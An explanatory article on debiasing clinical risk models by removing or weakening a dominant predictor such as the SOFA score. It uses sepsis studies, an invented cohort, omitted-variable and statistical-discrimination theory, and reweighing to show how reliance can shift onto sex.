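# Debiasing a clinical risk model by removing its strongest predictor: does reliance shift onto sex and other protected attributes?

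## What does it mean to debias a risk model by weakening its strongest predictor?

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome. The outcome may already be present, such as a malignant ovarian tumour, or may occur later, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Many risk models have a dominant predictor, usually a laboratory marker or a severity score, that changes the predictions far more than any other input does. Developers sometimes distrust this predictor and remove or weaken it, which they often call debiasing. The model must then rely more on the remaining inputs, which may include the patient's sex, age or race. Reliance has shifted onto sex if changing the patient's sex, with the other inputs held fixed, now changes the predictions more than it did before.

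### A model for sepsis

Xia and Yang (2026), in *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, built a fairly typical risk model. It estimates the probability of sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, in intensive-care patients with scarred lungs (pulmonary fibrosis). They started with 90 candidate variables, dropped those with too many missing values, and used a selection procedure to narrow the rest to nine predictors: sex, dementia, pneumonia, blood calcium, variation in red-cell size, three kinds of drug (antibiotics, glucocorticoids and drugs that can harm the kidneys), and the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing.

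Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities fit patients' known outcomes. In a simple model those numbers are coefficients, one for each input. Xia and Yang finally chose a small neural network, which has many more numbers to adjust. They trained it on 381 patients, 234 of whom had sepsis, and set aside 161 others to check it. The network returned a probability of 0.002 for one woman with a SOFA score of zero, no pneumonia and no antibiotics, and 0.97 for a man on antibiotics with a SOFA score of 5.

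SOFA was the dominant predictor, followed by antibiotics, according to SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Being female also raised the predicted risk, even though women made up 42% of the training patients with sepsis and 39% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Xia and Yang then deleted SOFA from the candidate list and repeated the whole procedure, from selecting inputs to final tuning. Removing an input and refitting differs from blanking it out in a finished model because refitting lets every other coefficient change. They did the same for antibiotics, pneumonia, and all three together. They reported how well each refitted model performed but didn't rank its inputs again, so their results don't show whether the model relied more on sex after SOFA was removed.

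### Measuring how good a model is

Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 161 held-out patients, Xia and Yang's full model scored 0.837. The score fell to 0.794 without SOFA, 0.798 without antibiotics, and 0.703 without SOFA, antibiotics and pneumonia. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the full model runs from 0.771 to 0.899, so the smaller drops are hard to tell from chance.

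Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model for ovarian cancer with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer now gets a predicted risk below 1%. Good calibration over all patients can also hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for women and too low for men. Checking calibration within sex, separately for women and men, reveals these errors.

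The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the patient had the outcome and 0.81 if not. Xia and Yang's six kinds of model scored between 0.147 and 0.178 on the held-out patients. Predicting the training data's sepsis rate, 61%, for every patient would have scored about 0.24.

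### Two meanings of debiasing

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age or race, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is an input that carries information about another variable because it is correlated with it. Hiding a protected attribute from a model may achieve little because the model can still use proxies for it. *Natural language processing for electronic health records in anaesthesiology* (2024) gives the example of a program that processes clinical notes without access to race. If features of the notes correlate with race, the program may still pick up a racial pattern.

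People use "debiasing" for two different aims, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One aim is to reduce a model's dependence on a suspect input. Machine-learning researchers usually discuss this as a problem of shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an input that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut as basing a model's output on such a correlation. For instance, models for diagnosing pneumonia have depended on which hospital an image came from. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the model's purpose, not on the correlation's strength, so even a perfect predictor can be the wrong one to use. Training doesn't discourage shortcuts, because it rewards the use of any input that predicts the recorded outcome. Debiasing in this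 sense has worked when the suspect input affects the predictions less or not at all.

The other aim is to reduce differences between groups. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising prediction models, defines algorithmic bias as predictions that benefit or disadvantage certain groups without a justified reason. It distinguishes this from "risk of bias", an older term for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used commercial model's performance by sex and found an AUC of 0.90 in women and 0.88 in men. These figures suggest that the model separates patients with and without sepsis about equally well in both sexes, but they don't show how much its predictions depend on sex or any other variable.

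Weakening a dominant predictor debiases a model in the sense that it reduces the model's dependence on that predictor. Developers often do this hoping to achieve a related goal, reducing differences between groups. But deleting a laboratory marker may leave the gap between women and men unchanged or widen it, and closing a gap sometimes requires a model that uses sex more.

### Why weaken a predictor that works?

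**The strongest predictor is part of the outcome's definition.** Under the current definition, known as Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers apply this to hospital records by requiring that the SOFA score rise by at least two points and that doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Xia and Yang's two strongest inputs are both part of this definition. That probably explains why 233 of their 234 training patients with sepsis had received antibiotics, compared with 96 of the 147 without sepsis.

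Methodologists call this overlap incorporation bias, and it is common. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (2021) reviewed 152 newly developed machine-learning models and could confirm for only 90 that the outcome's definition excluded the predictors. It is harder to tell how much the overlap inflates performance. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) found that some models use the same blood-sugar measures that define the diagnosis, but most studies don't report an otherwise identical model without them. Where researchers have made a clean comparison, the effect can be small. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) concerns a complication of parathyroid surgery whose usual definition includes a blood enzyme, alkaline phosphatase. The same enzyme, measured before the operation, was the strongest predictor. Redefining the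 outcome by calcium alone, while keeping the predictor, lowered the AUC from 0.933 to 0.912 and did not change the ranking of the inputs.

*Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines the other extreme, public datasets for autism screening. In these datasets, a rule assigns the label using the questionnaire answers, so a model that uses those answers only reconstructs the rule.

**It records treatment and not illness.** The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program in use at hundreds of American hospitals, took antibiotics as an input. By the time a patient is on antibiotics, a doctor already suspects infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 hospital patients. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. Using only predictions from before the patient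 met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%, and from before anyone had ordered a blood culture it was 53%, little better than a coin toss. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that the input data encoded the clinicians' own suspicions. (Treatment can also reverse a predictor's apparent effect, as in a well-known pneumonia model in which asthma looked protective because asthmatic patients got more intensive care.)

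Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's 2022 replacement across four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The improvement shouldn't be credited to the removal of treatment data, because the new version uses a different algorithm, each hospital system tunes it on its own patients, and Dutta and colleagues still list medication among its inputs.

**It is measured differently in women and men.** Troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is central to diagnosing a heart attack, and its normal range is lower in women. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification of patients* (2024) gives upper limits of 34 ng/L for men and 16 for women on one common test, and 16 and 9 on another. If the first test used a single limit of 34, a woman at 25 would count as normal despite being above the limit for women. In *Fifth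 Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, Mills, Newby and colleagues therefore require separate limits for each sex, to stop doctors from under-recognising heart damage in women. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, raises a similar difficulty.

**It will be missing where the model is used.** Many clinics in poorer countries cannot run blood tests. For the World Health Organization's cardiovascular risk charts, Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019), in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, therefore built a second version that drops cholesterol and history of diabetes and uses body-mass index in their place. Discrimination suffered only slightly. But of the people whom the laboratory version put above 20% risk, the simpler version put about 65% of the men above that line and only 35% of the women. Kaptoge and colleagues trace the discrepancy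 mainly to people with diabetes. Their own estimates suggest why women fared worse: at age 60, diabetes multiplied the rate of heart attack by about 1.9 in men and 2.9 in women, so a model without it loses more information about women. (Lowering the line to 10% on the simpler version recovered more than 97% of both sexes.)

### Ways to weaken it

Removing the predictor and refitting the model is the bluntest method. A developer who wants to keep some of the information can coarsen the predictor, for example by recording SOFA only as "low" or "high", or add noise to it, for example by flipping a yes-or-no marker for a random fraction of patients. Flipping 10% of the values preserves much of the marker's information, but flipping 50% removes all of it, just as deleting the marker would.

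A penalty acts on the coefficient instead of the data. Ordinary training looks for the coefficients that make the prediction error smallest. With a penalty on the suspect predictor, whose coefficient is *b*, training minimises

prediction error + λ*b*²

where λ sets how harsh the penalty is. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows *b* shrinks towards zero, which is again removal. The other coefficients carry no penalty and are free to move as *b* shrinks.

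Reweighting changes how much each patient counts in training, without altering the inputs or editing the coefficients. If a marker is more common in men, a developer can give extra weight to women who have it and men who do not, until it is equally common in both sexes in the weighted data. More generally, the developer picks an association and chooses weights that remove it from the weighted data.

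### An invented cohort

A small example makes it possible to follow the effect of these methods by hand. The patients are invented. Half are men (*S* = 1) and half are women (*S* = 0). A marker *X* is present in 60% of the men and 30% of the women. A further finding *Z* is present in half of all patients, as if by the toss of a coin, and has no connection with sex or with the marker. Each patient's true risk of the outcome is

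risk = 0.05 + 0.40*X* + 0.02*S* + 0.10*Z*

Everyone starts at a 5% risk. The marker adds 40 percentage points, being male adds 2, and *Z* adds 10. Since half of every group has *Z*, it raises each group's average by 5 points.

| Group | Share of all patients | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the marker | 30% | 0.52 |
| Men without the marker | 20% | 0.12 |
| Women with the marker | 15% | 0.50 |
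| Women without the marker | 35% | 0.10 |

The average risk over the whole cohort is 0.29. The marker is the dominant predictor, with a coefficient twenty times that of sex. Among patients with the same marker status, the average risks of men and women differ by only 2 points. But two thirds of the patients with the marker are men, so the marker and sex are proxies for each other.

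## Why can removing a strong predictor make sex matter more?

In the invented cohort, the marker is twice as common in men as in women. If a developer removes the marker and refits the model, the coefficient for sex gets larger because sex still partly predicts whether a patient has the marker. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for a linear model they can calculate its size exactly.

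### Following the arithmetic

Suppose a developer fixes the marker's coefficient at some value *b*, below its true value of 0.40, and lets training choose the other coefficients. The model now leaves out a piece of each patient's risk, (0.40 − *b*)*X*. The other inputs can make up for it only as far as they predict the marker. *Z* doesn't predict it at all. Sex does: the marker's average is 0.30 among women and 0.60 among men, which is 0.30 + 0.30*S*. The best available stand-in for the missing piece is therefore

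(0.40 − *b*) × (0.30 + 0.30*S*)

The part without *S* is the same for everyone and goes into the baseline. The part with *S* joins the 0.02 that sex had already:

sex coefficient = 0.02 + 0.30 × (0.40 − *b*)

The formula gives the original 0.02 when *b* is 0.40, 0.08 when *b* is 0.20, and 0.14, seven times the original, when the marker is removed. A penalty on the marker works the same way, because once it has shrunk *b* to some value, the formula determines the remaining coefficients.

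| Group | Average prediction, *b* = 0.40 | *b* = 0.20 | Marker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the marker | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Men without the marker | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Women with the marker | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Women without the marker | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

When the marker is removed and the model is refitted, the average prediction for a woman with the marker falls from 0.50 to 0.22, and for a man without it rises from 0.12 to 0.36, although nothing about either patient has changed. If a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, the original model selects every patient with the marker and nobody else, while the refitted model selects every man and no women.

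The average gap between the sexes, though, is 0.14 in all three columns. In the original model, 0.12 of the gap comes through the marker (0.40 times the 30-point difference in how common it is) and 0.02 comes through sex itself. After removal, all 0.14 comes through sex. A developer who compared only the average predictions for men and women would see no change.

The same reasoning works for any linear model that has sex as an input:

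new sex coefficient = old sex coefficient + removed predictor's coefficient × its difference between the sexes

The difference that counts here is the one between men and women who have the same values of all the remaining inputs.

### When the shift happens, and when it doesn't

Removing a strong predictor shifts reliance onto sex only if that predictor differs between men and women who are alike on everything still in the model.

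If 45% of each sex had the marker, removing it would leave the sex coefficient at 0.02. Sex would still move up in a ranking of inputs, but only because the input above it had been removed. Reweighting, which the next section covers, artificially balances the marker between the sexes.

The coefficient also stays at 0.02 if another input replaces the marker completely. If a second laboratory test always gives the same result as the first, men and women with the same result on the second test don't differ in the marker, so sex adds no information about it. If the substitute is imperfect, some of the model's reliance can shift onto sex. In Xia and Yang's sepsis model, for example, any other candidate variable that tracks organ failure could have supplied some of the information that SOFA provided.

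Removing the marker can also make sex matter less. If the marker were 5 percentage points more common in women, removing it would subtract 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 from the sex coefficient, bringing it to zero. At 10 points, the coefficient would be −0.02, as large as at the start but now raising the predicted risk for women. Beyond 10 points, sex would matter more than it originally did, in the opposite direction. So in this cohort, removal reduces reliance on sex only if the marker is more common in women by less than 10 points.

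This assumes that sex is an input. If it isn't, the lost information shifts to any proxies for sex that the model has, or disappears. In the example cohort, the only other input is *Z*, which isn't a proxy for anything, so a model without sex and the marker would predict an average risk of 0.29 for both sexes. That is 7 percentage points too low for men and 7 too high for women. A later section examines this calibration problem.

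### Logistic coefficients are a poor yardstick

Many clinical risk models are logistic. They add up their coefficients on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of no outcome, and then convert the total into a probability. When a developer removes a strong predictor, the remaining coefficients change, including the one for sex, even if that predictor has no connection with sex.

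Take a different invented population, in which half of the men and half of the women have a marker.

| | Women's risk | Men's risk | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 |
| With the marker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Marker removed from the model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.33 |

Removing the marker lowers the coefficient for sex from about 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) to about 0.85 (the logarithm of 2.33). A developer who compared the two coefficients would conclude that the model relied less on sex after the removal, even though the average effect of sex on predicted probability is unchanged. Before the removal, switching a patient from female to male added 15 percentage points for patients without the marker and 25 for those with it, an average of 20. After the removal, it adds 20 for everyone.

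Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and the shrinkage can hide all or part of a real shift in reliance. It is safer to switch each patient's recorded sex while keeping the other inputs fixed, average the change in predicted probability, and compare that average between the original and refitted models.

### A noisy marker does the same thing by degrees

Economists reached the same result through the theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s. It explains how an unprejudiced employer could still treat two equally able applicants differently. The employer can't see ability directly and has only an imperfect signal of it, such as a test score. If groups differ in average ability, an applicant's group provides some further information, and that information is more useful when the test is less accurate. *Recent Contributions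 to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a large effort by economists to check the classical theories against data from labour, housing and credit markets.

For a medical marker the theory gives a simple rule. If both the true values within each group and the errors follow bell curves, the best guess of a patient's true value is

γ × reading + (1 − γ) × group mean

Here γ is the share of the variation in readings within a group that reflects real differences between people rather than error. It ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

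Suppose a marker's true level averages 60 in men and 30 in women, and a man and a woman both have a reading of 50. With γ = 0.9, the best guesses of their true levels are 51 for the man and 48 for the woman. With γ = 0.5, they are 55 and 40. With γ = 0, the reading carries no information, which is equivalent to removing the marker, so the best guess for each patient is the group average, 60 or 30. The gap between two patients with identical readings is (1 − γ) × 30, so it grows steadily as the reading gets worse.

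Adding noise on purpose, one of the milder ways to weaken a predictor, therefore also increases the sex coefficient. If a developer flips the example cohort's marker for a random 10% of patients and refits the model, the coefficient rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, which is more than a third of the increase caused by deleting the marker. Flipping 25% raises it to about 0.11, and flipping 50% raises it to 0.14, the same as deletion. (A flipped yes-or-no marker follows a slightly different formula from the one above, because its errors depend on the true value.)

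Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked this out for machine-learning models. Earlier explanations of why models perform unevenly across groups usually assumed that something was wrong with the data for one group: too few examples, noisier measurements, biased labels. Khani and Liang took all of that away. In their set-up the true features determine the outcome exactly, with the same formula for everyone, the training data are unlimited, and every person's features carry the same amount of random error. Group membership has no effect of its own. A linear model that can see it gives it a weight anyway. With one feature, that weight is

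(1 − γ) × feature's coefficient × difference in group means

Omitting a feature is the special case of infinite noise, where γ is zero. For the example cohort, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, exactly the amount that removing the marker added to the sex coefficient.

They also showed that if the model isn't given each person's group, two people with the same true features get the same prediction on average, but the model underestimates one group and overestimates the other. Giving it the group removes those average errors but makes it treat people with the same true features differently. Data from more people won't help with either problem, because the model lacks information about each individual.

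To test this on real data, the researchers added noise to features, or dropped features in random order, in three datasets: crime rates in 1,994 American communities, final grades of 649 secondary-school students, and final grades of 20,798 law students. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The weight on group membership rose wherever the groups had different averages. The law-school data provide a control because they can be split by race or by sex. Average final grades differed by 0.87 standard deviations between white and non-white students, but by only 0.005 between men and women. With sex as the group, degrading the other features did not create a gap in average error between men and women.

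When a strong predictor is noisy or has been removed, the weight a model gives to sex depends on how the sexes differed in the training data, so it can be wrong at another hospital. If the example cohort's refitted model is used at a hospital where 45% of each sex has the marker, it will still add 14 points to every man's risk, although the true average gap there is 2 points. The original model would get the gap right without adjustment. Khani and Liang found that retraining on patients from the new population removes the error only gradually. About a tenth of it remains after nine more batches, each the size of the original batch.

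### Beyond straight lines and average differences

The effect isn't limited to linear models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a version for any scoring rule built from yes-or-no features. They assume that the true score doesn't depend on group membership, so knowing the group adds nothing to the full rule. They also assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that the features that earn high scores are less common among its members. Deleting a feature simplifies the rule by merging people who differ only on that feature and giving them all their average score. If some of the merged people have different true scores, taking account of group membership makes the simplified rule more accurate, and it counts against the disadvantaged group.

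They illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged applicants who write well lose their chance to show it. And if strong essays are rarer among disadvantaged applicants, because their schools had fewer resources, the college can now predict better by marking down everyone from that group. They compare this to "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws came in. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see the record guessed at it from race. That explanation involves guessing at employers' motives, which isn't necessary when explaining a model refitted by least squares.

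Groups can also differ in how precisely their features measure ability. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, extended Phelps's theory to applicants with several features and studied what happens when a college drops one. In their model, both groups have the same average and spread of true ability, but the college learns more from the rest of a privileged applicant's application because it knows the schools and letter-writers better. The test score is therefore especially useful for judging everyone else. Although the college can correct for a feature that is lower on average in one group, it generally can't correct for one that is less precise.

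In the formula for noisy readings, suppose that average ability is 50 in both groups and that, once the test is removed, γ is 0.8 for the more familiar group and 0.4 for the less familiar one. For two applicants with a reading of 80, one from each group, the best guesses are 74 and 62. For two with a reading of 20, they are 26 and 38. The less familiar group gets lower guesses at high readings and higher guesses at low readings, and the differences cancel on average. A risk model could behave the same way if its remaining inputs were less informative about women. A single coefficient for sex would then be close to zero, but switching a patient's sex could still change the prediction a good deal if the model allowed sex to interact with other inputs.

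Garg and colleagues don't conclude that colleges should always keep the test, because requiring it excludes applicants who can't afford it or don't take it. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test sometimes improved every measure of merit and fairness and sometimes worsened them all, depending on how informative the other features were and who applied.

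### More coefficients than patients

Everything so far would hold even with unlimited data. A model with more coefficients than training examples (an overparameterised model) can shift its reliance for another reason. Many sets of coefficients fit its training data perfectly, and the usual training method, at least for linear models, tends to reach the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

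Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The single training case has an outcome of 2. One genuine feature and two spurious ones equal 1, and the other genuine features are 0. Any three coefficients that add up to 2 will fit, and the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients sets each to 2/3. If a developer deletes one spurious feature, the same rule gives the other two nonzero features a coefficient of 1 each. The remaining spurious feature's coefficient rises by half because only two coefficients now add up to 2, even though the feature is no more informative than before.

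Khani and Liang argue more broadly that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy, and lower it far more for some groups than others, even when the remaining features completely determine the outcome. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to detect whether the person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings label lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95% to 84% for people wearing both.

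They then checked whether removing one spurious feature increases reliance on another. They removed hair colour from a network that used both hair colour and earrings. Accuracy on people wearing only earrings, the group that the earrings shortcut harms most, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy under the worst choice of earrings label for each photograph fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. Both drops are small but in the predicted direction.

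How much this applies to medicine depends mainly on the amount of data. In their experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. A formula with nine coefficients fitted to 100,000 patients has little room for arbitrary sharing, but a neural network trained on 381 patients, like Xia and Yang's, may have a lot.

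### Worse errors without a larger coefficient

Researchers who study shortcuts in image recognition have often met the same problem, which they call Whac-a-Mole. When they suppress one shortcut, the model starts relying on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this among the field's open challenges. Until recently, there was little theory about when to expect it.

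Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses shortcuts that a developer neutralises by editing the training data, for instance by swapping the backgrounds of photographs at random. Alavi assumes that the inputs are unrelated to one another among cases with the same label. In a logistic model, this makes each coefficient independent of the others, so neutralising one shortcut leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Reliance therefore doesn't shift, at least on the log-odds scale, but errors connected with another shortcut can still become more common.

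One input sometimes offsets another that would otherwise cause an error. Suppose a woman has the disease, and a genuine symptom adds 2 to her log-odds, her marker adds 2, and her sex subtracts 3. The total is +1, and the model diagnoses her correctly. Without the marker, the total is −1 and the model misses her. Her sex now appears to be the cause, although its coefficient hasn't changed. Alavi calls the marker's lost contribution "accidental support".

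In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of accuracy changes in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. It also implies that neutralising more shortcuts never lowers accuracy for the worst-off group, even when particular groups lose accuracy. The example cohort doesn't satisfy Alavi's assumption, so the coefficient does change there. But a rise in errors among women after a predictor is removed doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on sex, which a developer has to measure separately.

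### Two proxies at once

Deleting a suspect input can also widen the gap between groups when the model has no access to the protected attribute. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) includes a short simulation of this in an appendix. Two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each take the value 1 or −1, and both are related to group membership. The outcome is very likely if the two inputs match and very unlikely if they don't. A third input has a small effect and no relation to the group. Wang and colleagues trained a logistic model on 50,000 simulated people and measured how far its predicted outcomes differed between the groups, on a scale where zero means no difference. The model scored 14.0% with all three inputs and 24.8% after they removed *X*₁ and retrained it.

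Their explanation is that the two inputs form a joint proxy, so removing one of them can't get rid of the group difference. The simulation's settings suggest why the difference grew. The inputs agree for 75% of one group and 80% of the other, so the outcome is almost equally common in both. But *X*₂ differs sharply between the groups, taking one of its values in 15% of the first and 75% of the second. A model with both inputs can partly offset one against the other, which a model with only *X*₂ can't do.

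Wang and colleagues invented this single case to make a point. Their model lacks the protected attribute, and the average gap between groups widened. In the example cohort, sex was an input, and the average gap between men and women stayed at 0.14 throughout. In other models that lack the protected attribute, removing a proxy narrows the gap, as most people would expect. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) offers a routine check. The developer removes each input in turn, refits the model, recalculates how unequally its errors fall on the groups, and tests whether the remaining inequality could be due to chance. If removing an input increases the inequality, this suggests that the input was limiting a disparity.

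### The same effect in reverse: motor insurance

If removing a predictor can shift its effect onto sex, adding the right predictor should reverse that shift. Motor insurers have run something close to this experiment. Young men tend to have accidents sooner than young women, and insurers long used sex to set prices. Some then began installing satellite trackers in customers' cars.

Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, analysed 8,198 drivers under 30 who had bought a policy of this kind from a Spanish insurer. They modelled the logarithm of the time until a driver's first at-fault accident, so a negative coefficient means an earlier accident. Their first model adjusted for urban driving, night driving, speeding, experience and the age of the car. The coefficient for being male was −0.118 (p = 0.02), which corresponds to an 11% shorter time to the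 first accident. When they added average daily distance driven, the coefficient became 0.017 (p = 0.74).

The omitted-variable formula closely accounts for the change. Men drove 34.0 km a day on average and women 28.1, and each extra kilometre had a coefficient of −0.023. Multiplying the difference in distance by that coefficient and adding the 0.017 gives −0.120, close to the −0.118 that Ayuso and colleagues estimated without distance. The match is partly luck, because the formula calls for the difference in distance between men and women who are alike on the other inputs, and the other coefficients changed too. Still, most of what the model without distance attributed to being male seems to have been due to distance.

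Ayuso and colleagues conclude that driving data can replace sex in setting premiums, which was useful because European rules had stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices. The sample was limited to young customers who had chosen this type of policy, and the data record only the main driver's sex, although families often share a car. A non-significant coefficient also doesn't prove that sex has no effect, and the 95% interval around the second estimate runs from about 8% less time before a man's first accident to about 12% more.

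## Does reweighting the data do the same as removing the predictor?

Reweighting can have a very different effect from removal, depending on which two variables the developer chooses to make unrelated. In the example cohort, removing the marker and refitting raised the effect of sex from 2 to 14 percentage points. One set of weights gives an effect of roughly 2 to 4 points. Another keeps the effect at 2 points even if the developer then deletes the marker. The weights usually chosen in work on fairness reverse the effect, so that being male lowers the predicted risk by up to 15 points.

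### Calculating the weights

The method comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who call it reweighing. They wanted to learn from records that reflect past discrimination, such as hiring decisions, without reproducing it. A person's weight depends on which combination of two characteristics the person has:

weight = share of people expected to have the combination if the two were unrelated ÷ share who actually have it

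In their example, five men and five women apply for a job, and the employer accepts four of the men and two of the women. Since 60% of all applicants were accepted and half were women, accepted women would make up 30% of the total if acceptance were unrelated to sex. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. Each rejected woman gets 0.67, each accepted man 0.75, and the one rejected man 2. The two accepted women now count as three people and the three rejected women as two, so the women's weighted acceptance rate is 60%, the same as the men's. The applicants' records are unchanged, and the weights still add up to ten.

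Training then proceeds as usual, except that an error on someone with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as an error on someone with a weight of 1. The weights are used only in training, and Kamiran and Calders tested their models on unweighted data.

They always pair a protected attribute with the outcome, as does AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness. But the formula works for any two variables, so a developer who distrusts a laboratory marker can choose from three pairs. The table shows how each choice affects the example cohort, assuming unlimited data and a model that takes sex and the marker as inputs and can assign each of the four groups its own probability.

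| | Original data | Marker and outcome made unrelated | Marker and sex made unrelated | Sex and outcome made unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, men with the marker | 52% | 30% | 52% | 44% |
| Prediction, men without it | 12% | 32% | 12% | 9% |
| Prediction, women with the marker | 50% | 28% | 50% | 59% |
| Prediction, women without it | 10% | 27% | 10% | 14% |
| Effect of being male, with the marker (points) | +2 | +1.6 | +2 | −15 |
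| Effect of being male, without it (points) | +2 | +4.3 | +2 | −5 |
| Effect of being male if the developer also deletes the marker (points) | +14 | +2.8 | +2 | 0 |

### Breaking the link between the marker and the outcome

Reweighting the data so that the marker and the outcome are unrelated is the closest equivalent to removing the marker. In the cohort, 45% of patients have the marker and 29% have the outcome, so 13.05% would have both if the two were unrelated. But 23.1% have both, so each of these patients gets a weight of 0.1305 ÷ 0.231 = 0.56. The weights for the other three combinations of marker and outcome are calculated the same way.

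| | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| Without the marker | 2.70 | 0.80 |

Reweighting the data removes nearly all of the marker's influence. Before reweighting, having the marker raised predicted risk by 40 percentage points for both men and women. After reweighting, it lowers predicted risk by about 2 points for men and raises it by half a point for women. The predictions for men and women, with and without the marker, all lie between 27% and 32%.

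Sex now has a larger effect than the marker, mainly because the marker's effect has vanished. Averaged over all patients, the effect of sex has risen only from 2 points to 3. Sex ranks below *Z* when the model has that input too. A simple linear model with all three inputs, fitted to the weighted data, gives *Z* an effect of 16 points, sex 3 and the marker almost nothing.

The effect of sex changes slightly because reweighting changes the predicted risk in each marker group. The weights multiply the odds of the outcome by 0.39 for patients with the marker and by 3.4 for those without it. Men and women in the same marker group get the same multiplier, so the ratio of men's odds to women's is unchanged, at 1.08 with the marker and 1.23 without. But the same odds ratio produces a different gap in percentage points at different levels of risk. For patients without the marker, predictions have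 risen from around 11% to around 30%, where a given odds ratio produces a larger gap. This also explains why the effect of *Z* grew from 10 points to 16.

Removing the predictor increases the effect of sex because the outcome rates stay at 36% for men and 22% for women, and the model then attributes more of that gap to sex. Reweighting changes the rates to 30.4% and 27.6%, which leaves a much smaller gap to attribute to sex.

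Reweighting avoids most of the shift onto sex, but it doesn't preserve the marker's predictive information. For a woman with the marker, whose true risk is 50%, the reweighted model predicts 28% and the model without the marker predicts 22%.

Reweighting also works poorly when the predictor almost determines the outcome, which is a common reason for distrusting a predictor. In Xia and Yang's sepsis data, all but one of the training patients with sepsis had received antibiotics. If antibiotics and sepsis were unrelated, about 32 patients would have had sepsis and no antibiotics. That one patient would therefore get a weight of about 32, and any of their characteristics, including their sex, could affect the whole model. If there had been no such patient, reweighting could not have represented that group at all.

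### Balancing the marker between the sexes

A developer can instead reweight the data so that the marker is equally common in men and women. Men with the marker get a weight of 0.75 and men without it 1.375. Women with the marker get 1.5 and women without it 0.79. In the weighted data, 45% of each sex has the marker.

Reweighting alone doesn't change the predictions of a model with both inputs, because everyone in a group has the same weight and so the risk within each group stays the same. The marker remains the strongest predictor, with an effect of 40 points.

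Reweighting helps if the developer then deletes the marker. The refitted model predicts 30% for men and 28% for women, so the effect of sex remains 2 points. The marker no longer differs between the sexes in the weighted data, so the model can't use sex as a proxy for it.

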